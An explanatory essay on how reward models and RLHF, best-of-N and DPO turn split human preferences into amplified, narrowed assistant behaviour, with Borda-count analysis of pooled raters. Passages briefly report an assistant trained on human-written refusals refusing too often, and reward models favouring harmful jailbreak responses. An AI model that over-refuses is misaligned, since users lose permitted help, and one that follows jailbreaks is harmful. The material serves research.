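If a reward model followed the ideal fit, training it on every rater's label would produce small reward gaps for pairs the raters disagreed on and large gaps for pairs they agreed on. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested this using the individual labels behind MultiPref and HelpSteer2, which had previously been available only in combined form. Four raters judged each of MultiPref's roughly 10,000 pairs, picking a winner or a tie and marking each preference as slight or significant. HelpSteer2's raters scored each response in about 12,000 pairs separately from 1 to 5, so the researchers used the difference between the two scores as the preference.

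The researchers identified ten causes of disagreement. Besides length and errors, these include underspecified prompts. When a prompt asked for a pretend PostgreSQL server, one model described how robust it was and another displayed a command prompt, and both are fair readings of the request. Three more causes concern style (format, technical complexity and aesthetic taste), and the other four concern refusals, including whether to refuse at all and which of two refusals is better. Aesthetic taste was a cause of disagreement in 14% of the disputed pairs sampled from MultiPref and 22% of those from HelpSteer2. These shares are approximate, since the researchers agreed only moderately when they classified the same pairs (kappa was just under 0.6).

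The main experiment used Bradley–Terry reward models based on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. One version learned from majority labels and the other from every individual label. For held-out pairs, the experiment recorded the probability each model gave to the response it scored higher. This measures how decisive a model is, whether or not its choice is right.

| Held-out pairs | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all labels |
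|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rater rejected the majority's choice | 0.786 | 0.669 | 0.751 | 0.718 |
| Most raters declared a tie | 0.663 | 0.580 | 0.673 | 0.631 |
| Raters disagreed | 0.798 | 0.663 | 0.722 | 0.678 |
| Raters significantly preferred opposite responses | 0.820 | 0.690 | 0.731 | 0.694 |

On MultiPref, the model trained on majority labels gave slightly larger gaps to disputed pairs than to agreed ones. Training on all labels shrank both gaps but left them nearly equal, at about 0.70 and 0.68 (probabilities of 0.669 and 0.663). The result is less clear-cut on HelpSteer2, where disputed pairs got somewhat smaller gaps, but a difference of 0.04 is still tiny. Ideally, the probability would be 0.5 for a two-to-two split and close to 1 for a pair on which everyone picked the same response.

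The ideal fit assumes that each pair has its own adjustable gap and plenty of labels. For a held-out pair, a reward model has only the two texts and what it learned from other pairs to predict which response will win and how many raters will object. The model trained on all MultiPref labels matched individual raters' choices 64.8% of the time, and its average probability across test pairs was 0.647. Its confidence was about right overall but barely varied with how divisive a pair was. The majority-label version was overconfident, with an average probability of 0.762 but an accuracy of 66.3%.

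The texts did contain some clues about disagreement. Zhang, Wang and colleagues also trained models that predict a mean and a variance for each response, and used them to identify pairs on which raters strongly disagreed. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best of these models scored 0.615 on MultiPref. The ordinary reward model trained on all labels scored 0.438 when the researchers treated a small gap between its scores for the two responses as a sign of disagreement. Size alone didn't solve the problem, since two much larger reward models trained by others, with 27 and 70 billion parameters, scored 0.494 and 0.400.

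Tests on newer reward models support the same conclusion, but less directly. *Artificial Hivemind* collected 25 labels for each of 500 response pairs and compared them with scores from six reward models that ranked highly on a standard benchmark. The scores followed human ratings noticeably less well where people disagreed or thought the responses were about equally good. As with the AI judges in the same study, some of this drop is unavoidable.

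Fang and colleagues trained reward models on four datasets, using either the majority label or the share of raters who chose each response. Training on the shares produced smaller gaps, as the theory predicts. Neither study compared the gaps for agreed pairs with those for disputed pairs, so the 2024 experiment is still the better evidence for that comparison.

### Testing a reward model

Developers usually test a reward model on pairs they kept out of training, measuring how often it scores the chosen response higher than the rejected one. RewardBench, which Lambert helped to start, made this a standard benchmark, and later benchmarks cover other languages, mathematics and tasks in which a model acts as an agent. Lambert calls this accuracy "a proxy for a proxy". The reward model stands in for what people want, and its accuracy on pairs stands in for how good an assistant it will help to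 train.

Accuracy also ignores the size of the gap, so a chosen response that wins by 0.01 counts the same as one that wins by 10. The Brier score takes confidence into account because it is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. Lower scores are better, and a model that always predicts 50% scores 0.25 when each outcome is a win or a loss.

When Fang and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on MultiPref, switching from shares to majority labels raised its RewardBench accuracy from 71.7% to 75.9%. But on PPE-P, a benchmark of human preferences, the same switch lowered accuracy from 59.3% to 57.1% and worsened the Brier score from 0.236 to 0.295.

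Majority labels are also a limited standard for judging a reward model. Suppose five raters compare each pair in a test set, splitting five to nothing on half the pairs and three to two on the other half. A reward model that matches every majority label scores 100%, but it agrees with only 80% of the individual choices. No single ranking could do better, but the 100% score doesn't show that raters preferred the other answer in one choice out of five.

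The majority can also depend on who does the rating. *Whose Gold?* (2026) found that expert and crowd majorities preferred opposite responses in 9.2% of the MultiPref comparisons it examined. The two groups still ranked the six models identically, because the reversals cancelled out in the averages. Six models are too few to show that this would always happen. A reward model learns from individual pairs, where the reversals don't cancel out, so training on the experts' labels would push some scores in the opposite direction from training on the crowd's.

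Two reward models can therefore have identical accuracy and still lead to different assistants. Suppose one gives every three-to-two pair a gap of 0.4 and the other gives it a gap of 4. This difference doesn't affect their benchmark scores, but the size of the gap determines how strongly the next stage of training favours the winner.

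## Training the assistant on the reward or directly on the pairs

A reward model scores answers but doesn't write them. Developers have three main ways to use its scores, or the preference pairs themselves, to change which answers the assistant is likely to give. In reinforcement learning, the assistant writes answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Best-of-N selection leaves the model unchanged and returns the highest-scoring of several answers. DPO trains the model directly on the preference pairs. Reinforcement learning and DPO usually share the same mathematical objective, which can turn a slight preference among raters into a strong preference in the assistant.

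### The objective and its solution

For one prompt, let π(y) be the probability that the policy gives response y, and π_ref(y) the probability that the reference model gives it. Training tries to maximise

expected reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The expected reward is the average score of the policy's responses. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y) ln(π(y) / π_ref(y))

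The KL divergence between the policy and the reference model is zero when they assign the same probabilities to responses, and it grows as the policy concentrates on responses that the reference model gives less often. The KL coefficient β sets how strongly training penalises this divergence.

Suppose the reference model gives answers A and B 50% of the time each, and raters prefer A by 55 to 45. If all their labels go into training, the ideal reward gap is ln(0.55/0.45) = 0.20. With β = 0.1, raising A's probability from 50% to 88% adds 0.077 to the expected reward and 0.033 to the penalty, for a net gain of 0.044. Raising it to 100% would add 0.100 to the expected reward and 0.069 to the penalty, for a smaller net gain of 0.031, so the best policy gives A less than 100% of the time.

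A little calculus shows exactly where. At the maximum, moving a sliver of probability from one response to another can't improve the objective, so its derivative must be the same for every response:

r(y) − β ln(π(y) / π_ref(y)) − β = constant

Solving for π(y), and rescaling so that the probabilities add up to one, gives

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)

The best policy is the reference model with each probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and then renormalised. Dividing the formula for A by the formula for B removes Z:

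π*(A) / π*(B) = (π_ref(A) / π_ref(B)) × exp((r(A) − r(B)) / β)

Only the reward gap divided by β matters, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. Readers can therefore learn little about the strength of training from a published β unless they also know the scale of the rewards.

### How a 55–45 preference becomes 88–12

When the reference model gives A and B equally often, and the reward gap matches the raters' split, the formula simplifies. If a fraction p of raters prefers A, then

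π*(A) / π*(B) = (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

At β = 1, the assistant gives A as often as raters chose it. At β = 0.1, the formula raises the raters' odds to the tenth power. Odds of 55 to 45, or about 1.22 to 1, become about 7.4 to 1, so the assistant gives A 88% of the time. At β = 0.05, the exponent is 20 and the assistant gives A 98% of the time.

| Raters who prefer A | A's probability at β = 1 | At β = 0.1 | At β = 0.05 |
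|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 69% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.9% |

The bottom row corresponds to the three-to-two split over the goldfish poems if the reward model is trained on all five labels. Keeping only the majority label would usually make the looser poem even rarer.

Amplification is sometimes desirable. If A is correct and B is wrong, users are better off with A every time, even if only 55% of raters noticed. Amplification can also help on questions of taste. Suppose users have the same tastes as the raters and each sees one answer. Always giving A pleases 55% of them. Giving A 55% of the time pleases only 50.5% (0.55 × 0.55 + 0.45 × 0.45), because some people who prefer A get B and some who prefer B get A. Amplification does harm when a user asks for another version and gets much the same thing, when thousands of people publish what the assistant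 wrote, or when the same 45% of users get the answer they like less on one prompt after another.

In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) report a controlled experiment close to this example. They trained models towards one side of everyday dilemmas with two reasonable answers, such as one that favours the individual and one that favours the group. In some of the RLHF runs, they flipped the labels on 45% of the training questions, which left a 55–45 signal. Across the set-ups they evaluated, the models moved increasingly towards the trained side, including on topics they hadn't seen in training. With the number of training steps held fixed, a weaker KL penalty also made the models less steerable under both RLHF and DPO, meaning they were worse at taking the other side when told to. The data were one-sided by design, whereas real preference data mix many signals,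 so the experiment shows that this training pressure can have these effects but doesn't measure how much it has affected any commercial assistant.

### Where the narrowing comes from

The solution multiplies two things, the reference model's probabilities and an exponential of the reward. Researchers have blamed each of them for lost variety.

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) focus on the reference model in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. They start from the objective with no penalty. Even if the reward model perfectly records that 51% of raters prefer A, maximising the reward makes the policy give A every time. The objective therefore needs an extra term, and they ask which one would make the policy give each response in proportion to exp(r), where r is the response's reward. This is the share that the Bradley–Terry model implies when extended to many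 options.

Their proof makes two assumptions: the policy can represent any probability distribution, and training finds the exact optimum. Call the extra term R(π). At the optimum,

r + R(π) + π R′(π) = constant

If the policy matches the raters' shares, then r equals ln π plus a constant. Substituting this in and integrating shows that R(π) must be −ln π, apart from two terms that don't affect which policy is best. The average of −ln π is the policy's entropy, which measures how spread out its responses are. The objective that produces this match is therefore reward plus entropy, with a weight of exactly one on the entropy.

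The ordinary KL penalty at β = 1 contains this entropy term, but it also contains ln π_ref, which favours whatever the reference model already favoured. The trained policy therefore matches the raters' shares only if the reference model gives every response equally often, which no language model does. If the reference model gives A 99% of the time and B the other 1%, and raters prefer B by 55 to 45, the best policy at β = 1 gives B only 1.2% of the time. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme form of this "preference collapse". It can happen even when the reward model is accurate and β isn't small.

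To see whether reference models are this lopsided, Xiao and colleagues sampled two responses to each prompt from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. The reference model often gave nearly all of the pair's combined probability to one response, while the reward model's preferences were more even. This is weaker evidence about opinions than it seems. They suspect that length is part of the cause, since longer texts are usually far less likely. A text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so two responses with the same advice could differ a thousandfold in probability from length alone. An opinion's probability is the sum over all the ways of wording it, which this comparison doesn't measure.

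The matching objective also had a practical problem. Its entropy bonus rewards the policy for spreading probability over many strings of tokens, most of which are nonsense. OPT-1.3B trained this way wrote unreadable text, with a perplexity (a measure of how improbable a text is, token by token) of 2,344, against about 7 for standard RLHF. So the researchers applied the bonus only to responses that the reference model found reasonably likely, and kept the usual KL penalty for the rest. This reduced the mismatch with the reward model's preferences by 29% on Llama-2-7B and 41% on OPT-1.3B. But the resulting models typically had lower entropy than those from standard RLHF, so the closer match didn't make their answers more varied.

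GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) examine both parts of the formula in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. By "mode collapse" they mean that the best policy puts nearly all its probability on one group of good answers when several groups are equally good, or nearly so. Their proofs also concern the exact optimum, regardless of which algorithm is used to search for it.

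When two answers have the same reward, the exponential terms cancel and the reference model's ratio remains, whatever the value of β. If the reference model favours A over B by 90 to 10 and raters are evenly split, the best policy also favours A by 90 to 10, and weakening the penalty doesn't change that ratio.

When the rewards differ, a small β turns even a slight difference in reward into a large difference in probability. GX-Chen and colleagues describe 0.001 as a commonly used value. At that value, if the reference model gives two answers equally often, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the higher-scoring one more than 10^43 times as likely as the other. A small β can also favour a rare answer. Suppose the reference model still favours A by 90 to 10 but raters now prefer B by 55 to 45. B gets 45% of the probability at β = 0.1 and 86% at β = 0.05. The two answers are equally likely at β = 0.091,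 which is the reward gap divided by ln 9. A smaller β makes the higher-scoring answer more likely, whether it is common or rare, so a distinctive answer loses out when it scores lower.

Some developers swap the two distributions in the KL term, hoping that this "forward" version will preserve more variety. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen and colleagues, ICLR 2026) shows that the forward version has a different optimum. But according to the paper's abstract, the best policies for both versions tend to concentrate on a single high-reward region under common settings.

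Other researchers draw seemingly opposite conclusions from the same formula. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the KL penalty prevents mode collapse, meaning that every response the reference model could give keeps a probability above zero. That is correct, but the probability can still be one in 10^43, so low that no user will ever see the response. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to the expected-reward term, which the KL penalty only opposes. This fits the 55–45 example, where the reference model was perfectly balanced and all the narrowing came from the reward, but in the 99–1 example nearly all of it came from the reference model.

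### Reinforcement learning with PPO

All of these results describe the best possible policy. Developers still need a way to get near it, because they can't calculate Z, which sums over every possible response. The classic method is proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, which OpenAI researchers published in 2017. One round goes like this:

1. The policy writes responses to a batch of prompts. One of them is a goldfish poem in tidy couplets.
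2. The reward model scores the poem at 1.3.
3. The program subtracts the KL penalty. If the policy is now twice as likely as the reference model to write this poem, the penalty at β = 0.1 is 0.1 × ln 2 = 0.07, which leaves 1.23.
4. A value model, which learns alongside the policy, predicts how much reward to expect on this prompt. If it predicts 0.90, the poem has done better than expected by 0.33. This difference is the advantage.
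5. Because the advantage is positive, the update makes the poem's tokens more likely. A negative advantage would make them less likely.

PPO also limits each round. With a typical limit of 20%, once a token's probability has reached 1.2 times what it was when the policy wrote the poem, raising it further earns nothing. The policy then writes a new batch and the process repeats. (Real implementations work out the penalty and the advantage token by token.)

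This takes a lot of computing power because the policy has to write new text throughout training and the developer needs four models at once: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value model. Two newer methods, GRPO and RLOO, replace the value model with comparisons between several responses to the same prompt. Developers choose reinforcement learning when they have enough computing power and want feedback on the policy's current responses rather than ones collected earlier. It is also the natural choice when a program supplies the reward.

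*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* notes that PPO approximates the ideal solution only if training runs close to convergence and the network is flexible enough. The actual result can be more or less concentrated than the ideal one. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model to answer with a random integer, either 1 or 2, and gave both answers the same reward. All but one of the ordinary runs settled on a single answer, usually 1, which the starting model already favoured. The ideal policy would have kept the starting model's ratio of 1s to 2s, so unless that ratio was already extreme, the training process caused some of the collapse. This is probably because reinforcement learning can only reinforce the answers it samples, so an early lead for one answer tends to grow.

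The effect was much milder in their test on creative questions, where they trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model against a reward model. The average number of functionally distinct answers fell from 4.01 before training to 3.96 with GRPO and 3.88 with RLOO, changes within the margin of error. A measure of variety in meaning fell from 0.220 to about 0.19, while variety in short word sequences rose. When the researchers changed the reward so that all responses above a quality threshold would be equally likely at the optimum, the number of distinct answers rose to between 4.14 and 4.62, but variety in meaning didn't recover. Although the mathematical optimum is collapsed, ordinary training on open-ended prompts can stop far short of it.

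### Best-of-N selection

Best-of-N doesn't require training the policy. For each prompt, the policy writes N responses, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. This suits developers who want to try out a reward model quickly or who can't change the policy's parameters. However, the policy has to generate about N times as much text whenever it answers a prompt.

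*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* gives an exact formula for how best-of-N selection changes a response's probability. If U is the share of the model's responses that score no higher than a given response, and there are no ties, best-of-N multiplies that response's probability by N × U^(N−1). With N = 4, the multiplier is 4 for the top-scoring response, 0.5 for a response in the middle, and close to zero for the worst.

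In the running example, suppose every version of A scores higher than every version of B. Best-of-4 then returns B only if all four samples are B, which happens 0.5⁴ = 6% of the time, so A's share is about 94%. The KL objective with a gap of 0.20 gives the same share when β is about 0.07.

Unlike the KL objective, best-of-N uses only the order of the scores. A's share would be 94% whether raters preferred it by 51 to 49 or by 95 to 5. A developer who kept every dissenting label, so that disputed pairs got small score gaps, would lose the benefit of those small gaps at this step. In practice, scores also vary within each kind of answer, so a good B will sometimes beat a weak A, which softens the effect.

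A distinctive answer can also be too rare for the reward model to pick often, even if raters would love it. If the assistant gives that answer once in 100 tries, four samples will include it only about 4% of the time.

### DPO

Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO in 2023. It rests on running the solution of the KL objective backwards. The formula gives the best policy for a given reward, so it can also be solved for the reward that would make a given policy the best one:

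r(y) = β ln(π(y) / π_ref(y)) + β ln Z

Z is still impossible to calculate. But the Bradley–Terry model needs only the gap between two responses to the same prompt, and Z is the same for both, so it cancels:

r(chosen) − r(rejected) = β [ln(π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)) − ln(π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected))]

Putting this gap into the reward model's loss, −log σ(gap), gives the DPO loss:

loss = −log σ(β [ln(π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)) − ln(π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected))])

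The loss is computed by running the policy and the reference model on two stored texts. The two models start out identical, so the gap is zero and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Each training step raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. As with the reward model, the steps shrink as the pair becomes well separated.

If training uses all 100 labels from the 55–45 example, the ideal result is the same as for reinforcement learning, with A getting 88% at β = 0.1. But most datasets have one label per pair. The loss then keeps falling as the gap grows, as it does for a unanimous pair in reward modelling. At the exact optimum, the rejected response would have zero probability whatever the value of β. In practice, early stopping and conflicting pairs prevent this, as they do for a reward model.

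Developers choose DPO mainly because it is simple and takes less compute. It needs two models instead of four, and the policy doesn't have to generate text during training. In 2024, Xiao and colleagues wrote that DPO was popular for small models, but that there was growing evidence it was less effective than reinforcement learning for highly capable ones.

*Index SLM Technical Report* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Chinese video platform Bilibili trained a small chat model with 1.9 billion parameters. After supervised fine-tuning on fewer than 100,000 examples, the developers ran DPO for a single pass over more than 100,000 preference pairs, with β = 0.1 and a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ on a cosine schedule.

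The pairs covered writing, instruction following and safety. For writing, the model answered each prompt several times, and an in-house reward model's scores determined which answers were labelled chosen and which rejected. Training with DPO can therefore still depend on a reward model. People wrote the instruction-following pairs by hand. For safety, the team first used refusals written by people as the chosen responses. The model assigned these refusals such low probability that training on them made it refuse too often and lose other skills. Refusals that the model wrote itself, when a system prompt told it to refuse, didn't cause these problems.

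On an in-house test of more than 300 prompts, DPO improved writing and open-ended answers, helped a little with instruction following, and left knowledge and reasoning roughly unchanged. Li and colleagues argue that comparisons suit writing because a writing prompt rarely has one best response. But at β = 0.1, DPO's ideal solution still raises the odds in favour of the higher-scoring response to the tenth power.

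### Where the probability goes in DPO

The DPO loss can improve even when the chosen response becomes less likely, because it depends on how that response's probability changes relative to the rejected one's. Suppose the policy starts with 4% on the chosen response, 2% on the rejected one and 94% on everything else, and training changes these to 2%, 0.1% and 97.9%. The chosen response is now half as likely, but the rejected one is only a twentieth as likely, so at β = 0.1 the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.58. The lost probability has gone to responses outside the pair. Researchers call the fall in the chosen response's probability likelihood displacement.

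How a language model computes probabilities determines where the probability taken from a rejected token goes. The model gives every possible next token a score and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. A training step that lowers the rejected token's score also raises the scores of all the other tokens, each in proportion to its current probability. The score of the most likely of these increases most, while the scores of unlikely ones barely change. This happens even when the rejected token is already very rare and suppressing it further gains little.

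*Gradient-Gated DPO* (Mouiche and Bahi, 2026) measured this on Pythia-410M, a small open model, using a public set of preference pairs from Anthropic. After DPO, the log-probability of the rejected responses had fallen by 26.35 and that of the chosen responses by 11.90, which made the chosen responses about 150,000 times less likely than before. The gap between the two had widened by 14.45, so the training had worked by DPO's own measure. The log-probability of the model's top outputs rose by 5.85, while that of unrelated responses fell even more than that of the chosen ones.

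These shifts are probably larger than in a typical recipe, because Mouiche and Bahi made five or six passes through the data, compared with the Bilibili team's one. Still, the shifts seem clearly to come from the push against rejected responses that were already improbable. When Mouiche and Bahi weakened that push, the log-probability of the chosen responses rose slightly, by about 1.2 from its level before training, and the gap still widened by more than 8.

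Because of displacement, preference training can fail to give people what raters chose. A rater may pick the looser goldfish poem over the couplets, and the policy may end up writing neither, shifting instead towards the text it already gave the highest probability. That text will often be conventional, since a model's most likely wording tends to be the wording most common in its training data. In such a case, the label would have made the assistant more predictable even though the rater chose the less predictable poem.

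## How pooling many raters favours the answer few object to

In the 55–45 examples, raters chose between two answers, and the one most raters preferred got the higher reward. With three or more answers to a prompt, the majority's favourite can lose. A reward model trained on all the raters' labels scores each answer by how well it does on average against the others. An answer that nearly every rater finds acceptable can therefore score higher than one that most raters like best and the rest reject.

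### The reward model as a vote count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied training data with hidden context, their term for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't given to the reward model. This includes, most obviously, who the rater is, but also the instructions the rater followed, since a developer may pool comparisons made for helpfulness with comparisons made for harmlessness. The reward model still has to give each response a single number, so it has to combine the conflicting labels. The researchers proved that it ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each response by its average share of wins against the others.

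Suppose a developer asks raters to compare three replies to the user in the earlier example, who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". P offers a prayer. C offers condolences and asks about the person who died. Q lists practical tasks, such as registering the death. Suppose 55% of raters rank P first, C second and Q third. The other 45% don't want a prayer, so they rank C first, Q second and P third.

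P beats both C and Q by 55 to 45, so its average win rate is 55%. C wins 45% of the time against P and 100% against Q, for an average of 72.5%. Q averages 22.5%. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to these results gives C a reward of about 0.53, P a reward of 0 and Q a reward of −0.99. C gets the highest reward, although a majority put P first and P would beat either rival in a head-to-head vote. If the reference model wrote all three replies equally often, the KL objective at β = 0.1 would make C about 200 times as likely as P.

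| Comparison | Raters who chose the first reply | Fitted model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| P against C | 55% | 37% |
| P against Q | 55% | 73% |
| C against Q | 100% | 82% |

No set of rewards can reproduce all three results. If C always beats Q, the gap between their rewards has to be enormous. P is about level with C, so P would also have to beat Q nearly every time, and it doesn't. The fitted model instead matches each reply's average win rate. It predicts that C wins 63% of the time against P and 82% against Q, which averages to 72.5%, C's actual share.

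The proof rests on that match. The slope of the loss for a single pair is, as before, the predicted chance of a win minus the actual share. When a response appears in several pairs, the slopes add up, and at the best fit they add up to zero. For C,

[σ(r_C − r_P) − 0.45] + [σ(r_C − r_Q) − 1] = 0

so C's predicted wins must equal its actual wins. Now take any two responses with different rewards. The one with the higher reward has a better predicted chance against every opponent, so its predicted total is higher, and therefore its actual total is higher too. (For both responses to face the same list of opponents, each one counts as tying with itself.) The ranking by reward and the ranking by Borda count are the same.

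*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the theorem that predicted wins match actual wins back to Zermelo's work on chess ratings. Early versions of the theorem assumed that the Bradley–Terry model generated the results. The theorem matters for AI assistants because it still holds when that assumption is false and raters want different things.

### How the other candidates affect the winner

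Without Q, raters would have compared only P and C, and P would have won 55 to 45. Q is nobody's favourite, and the assistant would almost never send it, but including it in the comparisons changes which of the other two replies users get.

Siththaranjan and colleagues assume that raters compare every pair equally often. Halpern and colleagues give a version of the theorem in which some responses can appear more often than others. In their version, C beats P whenever Q makes up more than a tenth of the candidates. If a model writes nine replies, of which eight are versions of P or C and one is Q, C wins. If the model then adds three more rewordings of the prayer and the raters' preferences stay the same, Q's share falls to one in twelve and P wins.

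Near-duplicates like these are common in language-model data because a model's responses tend to cluster around a few themes, with many small variations in wording. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that ordinary Bradley–Terry training is sensitive to near-duplicates in general. So even when a model writes a religious reply, that reply's reward depends on what else the model wrote.

Pooling doesn't always help the compromise. C wins the original example because everyone prefers it to Q, whereas not everyone prefers P to Q. Suppose the 45% had instead ranked Q first, C second and P last. C would then be nobody's first choice and nobody's last, but its average of 0.50 would put it behind P's 0.55. Adding a fourth reply that everyone found slightly worse than C would raise C's average to 0.67 and put it back in front. So the compromise does best when the candidates include weaker answers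 that resemble it. P can also win the original example if more than two-thirds of raters put it first.

Developers who replace each pair's labels with the majority winner are using a different voting rule, which Halpern and colleagues identify as the Copeland rule. It counts how many rivals a response beats by majority. P beats both of its rivals, so it should win, but only if the panels are large enough for their majorities to match the whole population's. A random panel of five picks P over C only 59% of the time, and P needs to win more than two-thirds of its comparisons to overtake C. Averaged over many panels of five, C would therefore keep its lead. P would need 19 raters per pair to overtake it, far more than NVIDIA's three to five.

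Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that a Borda count also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. If P's supporters all claimed to prefer Q to C, C's average would fall to 0.45 and P would win. Paid contractors have little reason to do this, but an organised group rating a public assistant's answers on a religious or political subject might.

### How closely real reward models follow the theorem

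The theorem assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can give any score to any response. Siththaranjan and colleagues checked a simple case by simulation, with options numbered from 0 to 1. Options below 0.8 were worth their own number to everyone, while options from 0.8 upwards were worth double their number to half the raters and nothing to the other half. Option 1 therefore had the highest average value, but its Borda count was only about 0.55, compared with about 0.90 for an option just below 0.8, which everyone found fairly good. The learned rewards followed the Borda count closely, so the options that half the raters valued most were well down the ranking.

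They also trained reward models on HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic with separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. They had GPT-3.5 relabel half the pairs by the opposite criterion, so that the prompt wouldn't reveal which one applied. They then tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick an assistant into giving a harmful response. The reward model trained only on helpfulness scored the harmful response higher 52.4% of the time, compared with 3.7% for the one trained only on harmlessness and 25.1% for the one trained on both. This confirms that hidden context affects real reward models, but it doesn't test Borda count in particular, because almost any way of averaging the two criteria would give a result between the other two.

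Real reward models also can't score each response independently, because the same parameters produce every score. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that this can break even the most basic property of a voting rule. In a simplified model whose reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, every rater can prefer one response to another and the fitted reward can still score it lower. This can happen because fitting favours the kinds of comparison that affect the total loss most, and the pair the raters agree on may not be one of them.

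Many datasets, such as HelpSteer3-Preference, pair only two responses for each prompt. No response then has several rivals to average over, and its Borda count is just its share of the votes, so the theorem can apply only indirectly. If prayers, condolences and lists of tasks recur across thousands of prompts, the network may plausibly learn something like an average score for each type of reply, but the theorem doesn't prove this. The data OpenAI collected for InstructGPT fits the theorem's assumptions better because it ranks several responses to the same prompt.

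### When a minority needs the answer more

Pooling can also let a majority's mild dislike outweigh a minority's strong need. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a hypothetical company whose assistant helps high-school students apply to college. The company asks its customers which responses they find more helpful. Some responses include information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most customers have high incomes and would rather read about something else, so training makes the assistant mention the grant less. The assistant becomes slightly better for most users, but low-income students lose information they rely on to work out how to afford college.

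Suppose 80% of customers have high incomes and lose 1 point of value by reading about the grant, while the other 20% gain 20 points. Including the information gains the average customer 3.2 points. But if everyone votes for the response that suits them, the response with the information loses 80% to 20%, and its fitted reward is 1.39 lower than that of the response without it.

With only two responses, Borda count is the same as majority vote, so it doesn't protect the minority. Pooling makes the distinctive answer lose in both examples, even though the majority preferred it in the grief example and the people with most at stake prefer it here.

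The researchers also show that each rater's contribution to a response's Borda count is the response's percentile in that rater's own ranking. This explains why strong needs count for so little. Information about the grant can rank no higher than first on a student's list, whether it saves the student ten minutes or makes college possible.

The harm in this case also depends on prompts leaving out students' family income. If students mention their family's finances, the reward model can learn to favour grant information for those who need it.

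### When the learned ranking matches average utility

Economists and philosophers call the value of an outcome to a person its utility, and average utility across users is one natural standard for an assistant. Siththaranjan and colleagues found a condition under which the learned ranking matches it. Treat each rater's utility for a response as the average across raters plus a personal deviation. If the deviations are independent from one response to the next and have the same distribution for every response, then the response with the higher average utility also gets the higher reward. (A technical condition requires that small differences between deviations can occur.)

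This describes raters reasonably well when they want the same thing and make random errors, such as people judging which of two summaries is more accurate. It doesn't suit distinctive answers, because opinions vary more about them than about ordinary ones. For example, people differ much more over an answer that offers a prayer than over one that offers condolences.

The ranking can fail even when most raters choose the better response in every pair. In the researchers' example, 60% of raters value the first of three responses at 10 and the rest value it at 0. For the second response, 90% value it at 3 and the rest at 1. Everyone values the third at 2. The averages are 6, 2.8 and 2, and in each pair most raters prefer the response with the higher average. But the first response's average share of wins is 0.60, while the second's is 0.65 because 90% of raters prefer it to the third. The reward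 model would therefore rank the first response below the second, which has less than half its average utility.

A better voting rule can't completely solve this, because the comparisons may not contain the necessary information. Suppose response A is worth 0 to every rater. In one population, response B is worth 3 to half the raters and −1 to the other half, for an average of 1. In another, B is worth 1 to half and −3 to the other half, for an average of −1. Half the raters in each population prefer B to A, so both populations produce identical data. Any method that uses these data must rank the responses the same way for both populations, and the ranking will be wrong for at least one of them. Siththaranjan and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't treat learned rewards as average utilities.

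### Whether a public assistant should give the consensus answer

Halpern and colleagues describe Borda count as favouring "breadth of acceptability" over depth of support. Some people would say that a public assistant should do the same, because it usually knows little about the person it is replying to. If it sends C to every grieving user, they all get their first or second choice, whereas P would give 45% of them the reply they like least, and an unwanted prayer could be hurtful just after a death.

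Average utility can fail to capture the advantage of an answer few people object to. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the users and 1 to the other half. Both average 2, but the first has higher Nash welfare, which multiplies people's utilities instead of adding them. Anyone who thinks an assistant should avoid serving some users badly to delight others has a reason to prefer it too.

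A rule that gave full weight to how strongly people feel would have helped the low-income students, but it would also give fanatics more influence. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences "could be quite dangerous". Borda count limits everyone's influence equally, but this means it treats a desperate need and a firm prejudice alike.

Halpern and colleagues report the standard objection that broad but lukewarm acceptance gives bland answers an advantage over distinctive ones, which attract both strong support and strong opposition. This matters most in creative work, where an inoffensive poem may be one that nobody wanted. A reader who dislikes a poem about a goldfish loses a few seconds and can ask for another, so there is little reason to protect people from poems they might not like.

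C's victory is also hard to defend as a considered compromise, because it depended on Q being among the candidates. Borda count doesn't measure how strongly people object, either. In the grief example, the 45% got what they wanted, but they would have got it even if they had found the prayer only slightly less suitable than the other replies. In the Pell Grant case, Borda count ignored the people who had most reason to object.

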